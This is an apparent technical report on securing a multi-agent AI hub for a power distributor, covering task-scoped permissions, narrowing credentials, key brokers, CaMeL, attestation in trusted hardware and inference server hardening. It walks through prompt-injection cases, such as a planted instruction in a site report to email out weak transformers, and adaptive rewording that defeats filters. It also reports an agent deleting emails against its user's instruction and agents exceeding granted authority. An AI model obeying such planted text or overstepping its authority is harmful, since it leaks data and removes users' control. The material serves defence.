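Access control failed in OMNI-LEAK because it considered only the user and the agent. The user was allowed to read the private table and so was the agent, but nobody needed social security numbers to find out which department somebody worked in. A stricter hub would also consider the task. If U is the set of actions the user may take, A the set the agent may take and T the set the task needs, the agent's effective authority is the intersection

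P = U ∩ A ∩ T

Suppose the distributor's maintenance planner asks for draft work orders before a storm. The gateway looks up the planner's permissions and chooses a template for this kind of job. It does this before any model reads a site report, so text in a report can't influence the choice. The hub then works out the work-order agent's authority as follows.

| | Read site reports | Read asset records | Draft work orders | Approve work orders | Send outside email |
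|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| This job | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Orchestrator's role | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Work-order agent's role | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Work-order agent in this job | no | yes | yes | no | no |

If the work-order agent passes the formatting to a helper agent, the helper may get permission only to draft. If one of the 11 site reports contains a planted instruction to email the list of weak transformers to an outside address, the orchestrator may act on it and ask the email agent to send the list. The hub blocks the request because this job doesn't include outside email, even though the planner and the orchestrator could both send it in other jobs. The clerk's trick fails too, because the clerk's own row would have a "no" under approvals.

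The intersection can be too strict. Hardy's compiler needed to write its statistics file, which no user was allowed to do, so limiting the compiler to the user's permissions would have stopped it from writing the file. Similarly, the distributor may want its clerks to see the average age of its transformers without being able to read each record. It can build a tool that returns only the average and give the clerks permission to use it. A job that starts automatically at night has no user, so the company should name an employee whose permissions the job will use, preferably someone with few permissions beyond those the job needs.

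The task's permissions are the hardest of the three to write down. Progent, a system for restricting agents' tool calls, can generate its rules automatically. According to Muruaga, attacks still succeeded against the automatic rules in 1.0% of cases on one benchmark and 3.9% on another, while handwritten rules stopped them all. Writing a template by hand usually isn't worth the effort for a one-off job, but it is for the distributor's inspection job, which recurs before every storm.

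### Credentials that can only narrow

When the orchestrator delegates a subtask, the agent needs a credential that proves what it may do. Copying the orchestrator's credential would give the agent too much access. OAuth, the usual standard for letting one program act for a user of another, can record who is acting for whom. But Muruaga notes that it doesn't specify how permissions should shrink at each step.

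One way to do this is with a "macaroon", a credential design that Arnar Birgisson and colleagues published in 2014. The hub has a secret key K and computes a signature for a new credential numbered n. Each holder can then add a restriction c and compute a new signature from the old one:

s₀ = H(K, n)

s₁ = H(s₀, c₁)

s₂ = H(s₁, c₂)

H is a keyed hash, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose c₁ is "storm inspection job only" and c₂ is "draft work orders only". The work-order agent receives both restrictions and s₂, but not s₁. It can add a third restriction for its helper, but it can't remove the second, because that would require working back from s₂ to s₁. The hub checks the credential by recomputing the chain from K and the listed restrictions, then comparing the result with the value it received.

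This method relies on the orchestrator to add the restriction, and an orchestrator that has been tricked might not add it. In Muruaga's design, trusted software outside the model calculates and signs the narrower permissions at every step, so the agents don't control the restriction. This adds work for the hub, but signing a narrowed credential took only about 0.015 milliseconds in Muruaga's tests.

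Credentials should also expire quickly. A ten-minute credential stolen at a random moment has five minutes left on average. That is too short for resale to a transfer station, but long enough for a thief who tries each key within ten seconds, as the operator on hrbrmstr's decoys did. A credential's permissions therefore matter at least as much as its lifetime. Long jobs need to renew their credentials, and the hub can refuse renewal once somebody has cancelled the job.

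### A broker for the keys

Even a well-confined orchestrator can leak a provider's key if the key is in its memory. A credential broker, a small separate program that contains no model, can hold the keys instead:

1. The orchestrator proposes a call and presents the job's credential.
2. The broker checks that the credential permits this call.
3. The broker adds the real key and sends the call to the model provider or tool server.
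4. The broker returns the result without the key.

An attacker who takes over the distributor's orchestrator can still misuse it, but only through the broker, within the running jobs' permissions, and until someone cuts it off. The attacker can't copy the 18 service keys and use them elsewhere. In AgentCorruption, by contrast, the researchers could use the agent's credentials on their own computers.

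The broker also needs its own page for entering keys. Otherwise, an intruder in the orchestrator could collect new keys, as the RAGFlow intruder did. Using a broker puts the keys back in one place, which is tolerable only because the broker is much simpler than a hub and never has to interpret a site report.

The agents should also run in separate processes or machines from the orchestrator, under separate accounts. Amazon separated the machines in AgentCore, but a shared set of permissions connected them again. n8n had a permission system but ran the user's expressions in the same process as the keys. Workers shouldn't have access to the machine's container controls, which the Kestra attackers exploited.

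### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

All these controls limit what a fooled orchestrator can do, but a hub can also stop untrusted text from choosing the orchestrator's actions at all. CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, divides the work between two models. The first reads only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. The second reads untrusted documents but has no tools, and it can only return values for the program to use, such as a date or an address. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks before every tool call that the values may be passed to that tool.

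In the storm job, the first model might write a program that collects the 11 reports, extracts each transformer's number and condition, sorts the list and drafts an order for the worst ones. A planted instruction to email the list would have no effect because the program has no email step, and the model that reads the instruction can't add one. If the program included an email to the repair crew, a report could supply a false address. The interpreter would detect that the address came from a site report and could refuse to send anything confidential there.

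CaMeL works less well when the next step depends on what a document contains. If the planner writes "do whatever the supplier's email asks", the first model can't write a program in advance. Someone also has to write the rules about which values may go where. A report that describes a failing transformer as healthy would still pass every check, because the program only needed a condition and the report supplied one.

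### How much work confined agents finish

Muruaga tested the downsides of confinement on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that pairs ordinary office tasks with planted attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the tasks three times. In one setting, the checks refused actions above a certain level of risk, and in the other, a simulated person approved them.

| Kind of task | Completed without checks | Completed when risky actions were refused | Completed when risky actions were approved |
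|---|---|---|---|
| Office work (email, calendar, files) | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack messages | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Weighted by the number of tests, the agents completed about 84% of their tasks without checks, 70% with refusals and 76% with approvals. With a person available, confined agents therefore completed about nine tenths as many tasks as unconfined ones. The loss was almost nothing in travel but 13 percentage points in Slack, so the overall figure is a poor guide for any particular hub.

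Other designs reduce task completion by about as much. Muruaga also ran Progent and found its completion rates in banking and office work within two points of the new system's. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks in its developers' tests, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The models and settings differ, so the small differences between designs mean little, but a loss of seven to nine points seems typical of confinement. The distributor would probably see a smaller loss on storm inspections, which it can describe in advance, and a larger one on its planners' unusual requests.

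### What Muruaga's system guarantees

Muruaga proves two theorems about the system. They hold for any program that follows its rules correctly, whatever the model does.

The first concerns the "blast radius", the set of resources an agent could harm. Each agent's scope has four parts: the resources it may use (R), the kinds of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the combinations of actions it may not perform (X). When scope S₁ passes to an agent whose role has scope S₂, the agent gets

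S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

An agent taking over a job can't gain permissions or drop prohibitions. The job also has a harm budget, and whatever earlier agents have used is deducted from what later ones may use. If the storm job may cause at most 0.5 units of harm and has used 0.2, it has 0.3 left. The next agent can still access a work order rated 0.05, but not substation controls rated 0.6. Since neither the scope nor the remaining budget can increase, the blast radius can't grow from one agent to the next.

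This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because it also allows the blast radius to stay the same. If the planner can do everything and all the roles are broad, the last agent in the chain can do everything too. Unit 42's AgentCore customers would have gained little from the theorem until somebody narrowed the default role.

The second theorem concerns combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing someone outside the company. If a forbidden outcome needs two kinds of action and the pair is on the prohibited list, a job can never include both. The hub finds the first action in the job's history and blocks the second, whichever order they come in. Prohibited sequences of three or more actions work similarly, and catch an agent that copies the confidential text into an innocent-looking file before emailing it.

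The proof assumes that the list is complete. When Muruaga removed one pair, the success rate of data theft on another benchmark, InjecAgent, rose from zero to 39.9%. Each kind of work had only three to nine pairs, so an expert can review them carefully, but Skyhawk's test suggests that even a careful administrator can easily miss a combination. The hub must also check actions one at a time. If one agent reads the file while another sends the email and the hub checks both actions at once, each check may find an empty history. The distributor's three gateway copies would need a shared history, just as they need a shared counter for rate limits.

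The theorems do not cover every attack. On InjecAgent, 60.4% of direct-harm attacks still succeeded, because each needed only one action that the agent was allowed to take. Similarly, an agent that is allowed to draft work orders could draft a harmful one. An attacker can also read a file in one job and send it in another, because the history restarts with each job. Muruaga designed the adaptive attacks used to test the system. All the benchmarks are artificial, so there is no evidence yet from a working company.

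### Who approves the risky actions

Muruaga's system decides when to involve a person by scoring each action on how hard it is to undo (u), how much it could damage (d) and how sensitive the data is (s), all between 0 and 1:

I = w₁u + w₂d + w₃s

The weights w reflect what the company cares about, and any action that scores above a threshold needs a person's approval. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, drafting an order (0.1, 0.1, 0.2) scores 0.13 and goes ahead. Approving an order (0.7, 0.6, 0.2) scores 0.52 and waits for a person. Each approval covers one action with its exact details and works only once, so an attacker can't get a small order approved and then use the approval for a large one.

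In the experiment, the approvals recovered about five of the fourteen points lost to the checks, but the simulated reviewer never got tired. If each of the distributor's 200 agents asked for five approvals a day and each took a minute, reviewing them would be a full-time job for two employees. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, reports that Amazon's top security engineer considers human review unreliable because people become inconsistent when they repeat the same check. Setting the threshold so that reviewers get 50 requests a day rather than 1,000 would probably catch more attacks, even though more actions would go through unreviewed. The reviewer should also see the action itself, taken from the hub's records, because a fooled orchestrator may describe it wrongly.

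An approval rule works only if something outside the model enforces it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an AI agent to suggest emails to delete and to do nothing until told. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts that the agent began deleting emails anyway, apparently because it lost the instruction while condensing a large inbox. Yue couldn't stop it by phone and had to run to the computer. No attacker was involved. The article also reports an October study at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of runs.

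*Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes guidance with the same conclusion from Amazon and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Both organisations treat instructions in a prompt as suggestions and recommend refusing every action that nobody has explicitly allowed.

### Training and filtering the models instead

Some defenders would rather make the models harder to fool. A company can choose a model whose developer trained it to ignore planted instructions, and add a filter that looks for them before they reach the model. This takes days rather than months, needs no templates or lists of forbidden pairs, and doesn't stop an agent from doing unusual but legitimate work. It can also catch an instruction to misuse a permission the agent has, which confinement can't.

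There is some good evidence that filters work. In another study, Unit 42 attacked Amazon's demonstration system for managing energy use, in which a supervisor directs three agents. Amazon suggested switching on the filter built into its Bedrock service, and Unit 42 confirmed that it stopped all the attacks. The distributor's hub is fairly similar to this system, so it would be foolish to leave such a filter off.

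But Unit 42 had designed its attacks before it turned on the filter. An attacker who knows about a filter can keep rewording the text until it gets through. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, then part of the standards agency NIST, published a test of this kind on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new attack testers developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. Models have become much more resistant since then. Muruaga cites a more recent competition with 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, in which success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models.

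Half a percent is a low rate for a person making an occasional mistake, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt has probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.005 of succeeding, an attacker needs 139 independent attempts for an even chance of at least one success. At p = 0.085, the attacker needs only 8. Real attempts aren't independent. A model that ignores one wording will probably ignore a similar one, so the true number may be considerably higher. But planting text in 139 invoices or complaint forms takes little effort, and the distributor's agents would read them all. A one-in-two chance that the hub emails out its list of weak substations is too high, however good the model is by ordinary standards.

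Fewer attacks succeed when the hub combines permissions with the filter and the model. If the filter and the model let through one attack in 200 and the permissions block every theft that needs outside email, that one attack can succeed only through an action the job already allows. For the storm job, that means a bad draft work order, which a person reads before approving. The distributor should therefore first set permissions for its most dangerous actions, such as approving orders and sending data out, and rely mainly on the model and the filter for the rest.

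All of this assumes that the permission checks and the broker run as the company wrote them. An administrator of the underlying machine could change the rules or copy the keys from the broker's memory without having to fool any agent.

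## Proving what software the hub runs

Anyone who administers the machines running the distributor can bypass its permission checks, so the company has to trust its administrators, its cloud provider, and the defences of both. *LLM-Driven Intent-Based Privacy-Aware Orchestration Across the Cloud-Edge Continuum* (Su, Islam and colleagues, 2026) assumes this trust. The system it describes keeps sensitive data on approved computers but offers no protection if someone takes over the central controller.

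The third view is that hardware should make most of this trust unnecessary. The hub would run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), and a planner's laptop or a key service would check which program was running there before sending it secrets. Some of the demand comes from companies that worry about their AI suppliers. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) connects this demand to recent public disputes over what OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had seen and kept from customers.

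### Hidden memory and measured software

The usual TEE on a server is a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and one physical server can run many of them. In a confidential one, the processor encrypts everything it writes to memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX had little memory and needed specially written programs, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a report from the AI safety institute MIRI. Confidential virtual machines can run most existing software.

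Encryption hides a program's data but doesn't identify the program. For that, the machine measures its software as it starts. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character of the software changes. In simplified form:

m₁ = H(firmware)

m₂ = H(m₁, operating system)

m₃ = H(m₂, hub program)

Each layer measures the next one before starting it, and no layer can alter what the layer below recorded about it. If an administrator adds a key-copying line to the hub program, m₃ changes. Replacing the operating system changes both m₂ and m₃. Nothing measures the lowest layer, called the "root of trust", so everybody has to rely on the chip maker's claims about it.

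### Who vouches for whom

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is a document from the Internet's main standards body that divides remote attestation into roles. To check its credential broker, the small program that holds the keys to outside services, the distributor could fill the roles as follows.

| Role | Task | At the distributor |
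|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The machine that runs the broker |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware | Intel or AMD |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements of approved software | The team that builds the broker |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the approved measurements | A service on the company's premises, or one run by a chip maker |
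| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's answer | The key service, which decides whether the broker gets its keys |

One organisation can take several roles, but some combinations leave the distributor trusting the party it meant to check. This happens, for example, if the cloud provider supplies the machine, approves the software and checks the evidence.

### One exchange from start to finish

Suppose the broker has just started on a rented server. It has an encrypted file containing the 18 service keys and needs the key to decrypt it.

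1. The broker generates a pair of encryption keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key can decrypt it, and that one stays in the hidden memory.
2. The broker contacts the key service, which replies with a random number it has never used before.
3. The broker hashes the random number together with its public key and gives the result to the processor. The processor signs a report that contains this hash, the software measurement and the state of the machine.
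4. The verifier checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that the firmware has the latest security fixes, that debugging is off, and that the measurement is on the approved list.
5. The key service recomputes the hash from its own random number and the public key it received. If the two hashes match, it encrypts the file's key with the broker's public key and sends it.
6. The broker decrypts the key in its hidden memory and opens the file.

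This sequence combines the method for releasing keys in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, with a safeguard from *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source prototype for running language models in TEEs. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing a report that the machine signed earlier, when it ran honest software. A timestamp could serve the same purpose, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that many TEEs lack a trustworthy clock. The safeguard from OpenPcc is to include the public key in the hash. Without it, the operator could take a genuine report, attach a different public key and receive the secret.

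The key service is now the most sensitive part of the arrangement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if it belongs to the cloud provider, an attacker with an administrator's account can edit the access policy and request the keys without defeating any hardware protections. The distributor could run the service on its own premises, but it would then have to build it securely and protect the connection to the cloud.

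Someone also has to remove retired versions of the broker from the approved list. A version that the company withdrew because of a security flaw still has a valid measurement, so an attacker could start it, wait for it to receive the keys, and break in through the flaw.

The exchange also adds a point of failure. If the verifier or the key service is down on a storm night, running brokers keep their keys, but the hub can't replace a broker that crashes. The company would need a spare verifier and a spare key service.

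### Which parts of the hub gain most

The broker gains most from attestation, because it holds the credentials that attackers want and has little code. The program that checks agents' permissions comes next, since an administrator who can alter it can remove every restriction on the agents. The distributor could also use attestation outside the hub. Birkholz and colleagues describe a power grid whose equipment accepts commands only from devices and programs that have passed a check. This approach would suit the distributor's substation controls.

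The orchestrator gains less from a TEE. A TEE would keep an administrator from reading the regional sites' reports in the orchestrator's memory, but it would not make an instruction planted in one of those reports any less effective. *OpenPcc* explicitly leaves prompt injection out of scope.

In OpenPcc's design, the user's device encrypts each prompt for one particular inference server, and the gateway forwards it without being able to read it. This protects prompts very well from a curious operator, but it also prevents the gateway from filtering them or counting their tokens. The distributor could run the gateway in a TEE too, or have the inference server count the tokens.

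Encryption ends when the hub sends a prompt to one of its six outside model providers. Unless the provider offers attestation as well, its staff may be able to read the prompt however well the hub is protected.

### Joining processor and GPU evidence

Inference servers run most of their computation on GPUs, which are separate chips with their own memory. A confidential virtual machine would do little to protect a prompt if it sent the prompt to the GPU unencrypted. Nvidia's H100 has a confidential mode in which the CPU and GPU encrypt the data that passes between them and the GPU blocks outside access to its memory.

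An operator could still present valid evidence about the processor and attach an unprotected GPU, so the user needs evidence about both. In OpenPcc, the virtual machine collects one report from the Intel processor and another from the Nvidia GPU. It sends both to Intel Trust Authority, a verification service, which returns a single signed result. The user's software checks the GPU model and confirms that the GPU started securely with debugging off and that its firmware matches Nvidia's measurements. The result also contains the hash of the server's public key, so the user knows that only this machine can decrypt the prompt.

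The prototype's rules accept processors whose status is "out of date", which is too lenient for the distributor because such a machine may lack the fix for a known flaw. A stricter rule would reject these machines, but it would also take servers out of service whenever Intel published a fix, until somebody installed it.

Some AI chips have no confidential mode. A confidential virtual machine can take exclusive control of such a chip, but the data then travels to it unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that this arrangement is not fully secure. Their design also does not cover the connections between GPUs, which matter for any model too large for one GPU.

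### What each deployment proves, and to whom

Apple has run the best-known service of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024. It handles requests too demanding for a phone. The phone sends data only to servers running software that Apple has approved, and Apple publishes that software so outside researchers can inspect it. *OpenPcc* objects that Apple makes the chips, runs the service and vouches for both.

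Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (June 2026) partly answers this objection. Apple now also runs the service in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. For any component that could leak user data, the evidence must come from at least two roots of trust made by independent companies, so one dishonest or hacked supplier shouldn't be able to fake it. Google and Apple also open-sourced the software that manages the physical machines, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026). Apple was still phasing in the full protections over the summer, and users still depend on Apple to approve honest software.

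Google launched its own service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. A user's device checks the first server it contacts, that server checks the ones behind it, and so on. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that the servers compare each other's evidence with internal values, which outsiders can't see. Google publishes a hash of each program, so anyone can notice when a program changes, but a hash doesn't reveal what the program does. Google has also hired an outside auditor. At launch, it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence but had not yet done so.

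Private AI Compute originally discarded a user's data at the end of each session, which left little for a later intruder to find. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* announced a persistent memory that works across a user's devices. Each new version of the software must be able to open the stored memory, so whoever approves new versions ultimately controls who can read it. A hub has the same problem because it must store the distributor's unfinished jobs so that they survive a crash.

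Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* described early research rather than a product when it appeared in 2025. In its design, most of the inference server changes often and is not trusted with readable data. Only a small program called the loader can decrypt prompts and the model, and it gets the keys after a key server has checked its evidence. This mainly assures Anthropic that the companies it rents computers from run the right software. The paper mentions that other parties could run independent key servers, which would extend the assurance to customers.

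*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* forecasts about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services of this kind by mid-2027.

The closest match to the distributor's needs is the encrypted version of Model Vault, which the Canadian company Cohere launched for businesses in September 2026. Before sending any data, the customer's software obtains evidence through Intel Trust Authority that the approved program is running. Neither Cohere nor the cloud provider is supposed to be able to read the data. Kerner reports that Cohere plans to publish the code of the whole serving system for auditors. Until it does, customers have to rely on Cohere's description of what the approved program does.

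Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges that the service's operator can still observe when requests arrive, how long they are and which model they use. At the distributor, a burst of long requests at midnight would reveal to the operator that a storm job was running. The operator can also stop the machine at any time, so a TEE is no defence against denial of service.

### How much slower it is

OpenPcc reports recent measurements from widely sold hardware, an Intel server with one H100, running Meta's small Llama-3 8B model. The tests compared the full system with the same server and gateway running unprotected, for 16 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. The protected system took a median of 6.7% longer to produce the first token and then generated text 3.8% more slowly.

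Short requests slowed down more. A 32-token prompt processed on its own took 29% longer to start, because the fixed work of encryption and checking was large compared with the model's own work. With 1,024-token prompts and many simultaneous requests, the difference fell below 1%. Most of a hub's prompts are long because they carry earlier tool results, so the distributor's slowdown would probably be near the low end of this range.

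Obtaining the evidence takes about two seconds, but many requests can share it. If N requests use the same evidence, the average cost per request in milliseconds is

2,032 / N + 1.53

The overhead averages 22 milliseconds per request over 100 requests and 3.6 milliseconds over 1,000. The evidence expires after five minutes, so a quiet server spreads the overhead across fewer requests than a busy one.

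These figures come from one small model on one GPU. A large model spread over eight GPUs has far more internal traffic to protect, so its slowdown could be quite different. But the alternatives that need no special hardware are much slower. *OpenPcc* cites THOR, which computes on encrypted data without decrypting it and produces about 0.2 tokens a second. At that rate a 128-token answer takes almost 11 minutes, compared with about a second and a half on the OpenPcc server.

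### What a matching measurement leaves open

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. In one of the break-ins that Microsoft investigated, attackers read the keys from a running LiteLLM gateway. The gateway would have passed attestation throughout, because it was running genuine LiteLLM, flaws included. In another, the intruder changed RAGFlow's start-up files. If those files had been measured, the altered server would have failed attestation at its next restart and received no keys.

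Restarting the hub's software often helps because an intruder who has taken over the running program has to break in again. Apple, for example, replaces its shared inference software after a short time. But restarts don't fix the flaw that let the intruder in, and model-serving software has had serious flaws.

A poisoned dependency is harder to deal with. If the distributor had built its gateway with one of the malicious LiteLLM packages of March 2026, the machine would have measured the credential-stealing code along with everything else. The company would then have put that measurement on its own approved list. Three precautions each reduce a different part of this risk.

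Pinning dependencies means recording the exact version and hash of each package, so that the build stops if it receives anything else. A pinned build would not have installed the malicious LiteLLM releases until a developer chose to upgrade. But a developer who upgrades while a malicious release is available can pin that version.

A reproducible build produces an identical file no matter who runs it. The distributor and an outside auditor can each build the broker from the same source code and compare hashes. If an attacker has tampered with one party's build machine, the hashes will differ. Build machines are worth attacking. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recall a 2016 demonstration in which the tools for building TEE software came over an unprotected connection, so an attacker could have altered them. A reproducible build doesn't help when the source code is malicious, because both parties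 then build the same malicious program.

A provider that wanted to spy on one customer could approve a special version of its program and run it only for that customer. If the customer's software refuses any version missing from a public, append-only log of approved software, the provider has to publish the special version where researchers can find it. Researchers need time to study it, so the log makes spying risky for the provider but not impossible. The log works much better if it includes the program itself and not just its hash.

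All three precautions are easier to apply to a small program. LiteLLM or a workflow engine depends on a lot of outside code and changes constantly, so nobody at the distributor could review each new measurement. A broker with a few thousand lines of code and almost no dependencies might change twice a year. Anthropic separates the small loader from the rest of the inference server for the same reason.

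TEEs have also had flaws that an attacker could exploit through software. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp in 2023, the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering, and two attacks on Intel's TDX in 2024. In February 2025 Google reported that a weak check would let an attacker load altered low-level code onto AMD processors. Chip makers treat such flaws as their responsibility and issue fixes. An approved list that also requires current firmware can exclude machines without those fixes.

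### Physical attacks with cheap equipment

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks that chip makers do not intend to fix. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Brief access to a server with DDR4 memory | About $50 | Intel SGX's hidden memory and AMD SEV-SNP's attestation |
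| WireTap | Access to a server with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | The key with which Intel SGX signs its evidence |
| TEE.fail | Access to a server with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Keys in Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, and through them Nvidia's GPU protection |

Battering RAM, by Jesse De Meulemeester and colleagues, used a device that behaved normally during the start-up checks and later misdirected the processor's memory requests. WireTap and TEE.fail only recorded memory traffic. The processors encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always produces the same scrambled result. SC Media reports that this repetition made TEE.fail possible. The researchers couldn't directly decrypt what they recorded, but they could work out secret keys from the repeated patterns.

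Earlier estimates put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, which only a government or a large company would pay. TEE.fail's researchers, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, used ordinary electronics instead. According to The Hacker News (2025), some of the keys came from "fully updated machines in trusted status", so installing every security fix would not have prevented the attack.

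Stealing a signing key does more damage than stealing one machine's data, because whoever has the key can sign false evidence for software running on an unprotected computer. A thief could run an altered broker at home, send the distributor a forged report with the approved measurement, and receive the 18 service keys. Even after the interposer was removed, the forgeries would work until the chip maker learned of the theft and revoked the key. The Nvidia result followed from the same weakness. With the processor's key, the researchers could run AI workloads without any protection and still pass the check, according to SecurityWeek.

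TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from the family of technology that *OpenPcc*'s prototype uses, so some claims about TEEs now look wrong. *OpenPcc* assumes an attacker who controls the physical hardware, but argues that this attacker couldn't forge evidence because the attestation keys are out of reach in the silicon. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a vendor's statement that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access".

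### The chip makers' reply

AMD does not plan to provide a fix for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP does not promise protection against physical attacks. AMD's short October 2025 notice, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, cites an earlier technical paper that excluded such attacks. Intel takes the same position.

The reply fairly describes what AMD promised, and it is easy to defend on engineering grounds. Preventing these attacks would require memory encryption that never produces the same ciphertext twice, plus a record of which version of the data is current. Early SGX kept such a record but could protect only a small amount of memory. Chip makers dropped the record so that TEEs could hold entire virtual machines, and without that change nobody could run a large language model in a TEE.

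Customers buy confidential computing because they don't want to trust the cloud provider, which has physical access to the memory modules. A guarantee that excludes physical attacks protects the distributor from the provider's remote administrators, other customers and hackers who take over the server's operating system, but not from a technician who tampers with the hardware or a provider that a government has ordered to cooperate.

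Large operators seem to accept that users have to trust the data centre and its staff as well as the chip. Google lists physical security at its data centres among the protections for Private AI Compute. Anthropic relied on its computer suppliers for physical security. Apple says it does not depend solely on confidential computing.

### Proving where the machine is

A signed report normally shows that a genuine chip produced it, but not whether that chip is in a locked data centre or an attacker's home. If the machine's location matters, the evidence should also show which building it is in.

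The simplest remedy is a list of known machines. Birkholz and colleagues recommend that owners who worry about physical attacks accept evidence only from devices they own, instead of from every device a manufacturer has made. Apple similarly keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in its service. A forger would then need the key of a machine on the list, so a key taken from a second-hand server bought for the purpose would not work.

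Other proposals try to prove the location itself. In October 2025, Filip Rezabek and colleagues suggested combining the processor's report with a second report from a security chip that the cloud provider controls, to show that the virtual machine is running in that provider's data centre. This would stop most outsiders but not the provider, because the provider vouches for the location.

The distributor could keep the broker's server in a locked room at headquarters, and give the passwords only to administrators and the door key only to guards, so that neither group has both. A thief would then need help from both groups, or an interposer and some time alone in the room. This works for a broker that fits on one server, but perhaps not for inference servers that the distributor can only afford to rent.

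The remaining dispute is about how often someone could use an interposer in a real data centre. Chip makers and cloud companies think guards, cameras and locked cabinets make the attack impractical, while critics think a $1,000 device and one bribed technician are enough. Fitting the device normally requires switching off the server to remove a memory module. A restart is a warning sign, but servers often restart for maintenance, and an attacker could fit the device before the server is delivered.

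A cloud provider could settle much of this by letting an independent team, posing as ordinary technicians, try to fit harmless interposers in working servers without the local staff's knowledge. If the staff caught all 20 attempts, the provider could be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of such attempts would go undetected. If the team succeeded even a few times, the provider could no longer claim that its customers don't need to trust its staff. A confirmed theft by interposer would be even stronger evidence against the cloud companies, though such a theft might leave no trace. A processor that encrypted memory without repetition, detected stale data and survived a year of attempts by the same researchers would answer the critics, provided that it ran large models at an acceptable speed.

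## Hardening the inference servers behind the gateway

The distributor runs a few inference servers for data that must not leave the building, and only the gateway should connect to them. Keeping strangers off the network would have prevented attacks through most of the flaws that researchers have found in inference servers since 2024, but a few of the worst can be exploited without a direct connection. An attacker might still reach the servers through a request that the gateway has no reason to refuse.

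### What happens to a request inside the server

When the server starts, it loads the model from files. These can contain program code as well as numbers, so an attacker who controls the files can take over the server before it receives any requests. Each request then goes through five steps:

1. The server converts the text into tokens and decodes any image or video. A flaw in the decoder can let a specially made file take control of the program.
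2. The request waits in a queue. Expensive requests can clog it, and the processes that manage it often exchange data over network connections that an attacker may be able to reach.
3. The scheduler combines work from many callers into a batch. In the vLLM set-up that Sun and Xiao (2026) tested for *Where the Savings Go*, a batch held up to 2,048 tokens. All the callers share one program, so anyone who takes it over can read all their prompts.
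4. The model processes the prompt, which engineers call prefill, and stores the results in a cache. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the server reuses the stored results and answers sooner. The time saved can reveal that someone has already sent that text.
5. The model generates the answer one token at a time, and the server sends it out. An intruder can use the same outgoing connection to steal the model.

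### Servers without a login

Wiz lists Ollama, a popular program for running models, among the many AI tools that require no login by default. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, ran Ollama decoys from October 2025 to January 2026 and recorded 91,403 attack sessions. Two addresses produced 80,469 of these in eleven days. They tried more than 70 models, sending harmless questions, such as how many states the United States has, to find out which would answer. GreyNoise believes a professional was building a list of targets, because both addresses had a history of exploiting known flaws. The scan searched for misconfigured proxies that would give access to commercial models, so most of the sessions these decoys recorded were attempts to find gateways.

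In a smaller campaign, attackers used Ollama's model-download feature to make the decoys contact outside addresses. GreyNoise thinks the attackers were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters.

### Messages that run as code

Large inference programs divide their work among processes that send each other data. Many used pickle, a Python format that can include instructions for the receiving program to run while it unpacks the data. In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack unpacked pickle data from network connections that required no login, so anyone who could connect could run code on the server.

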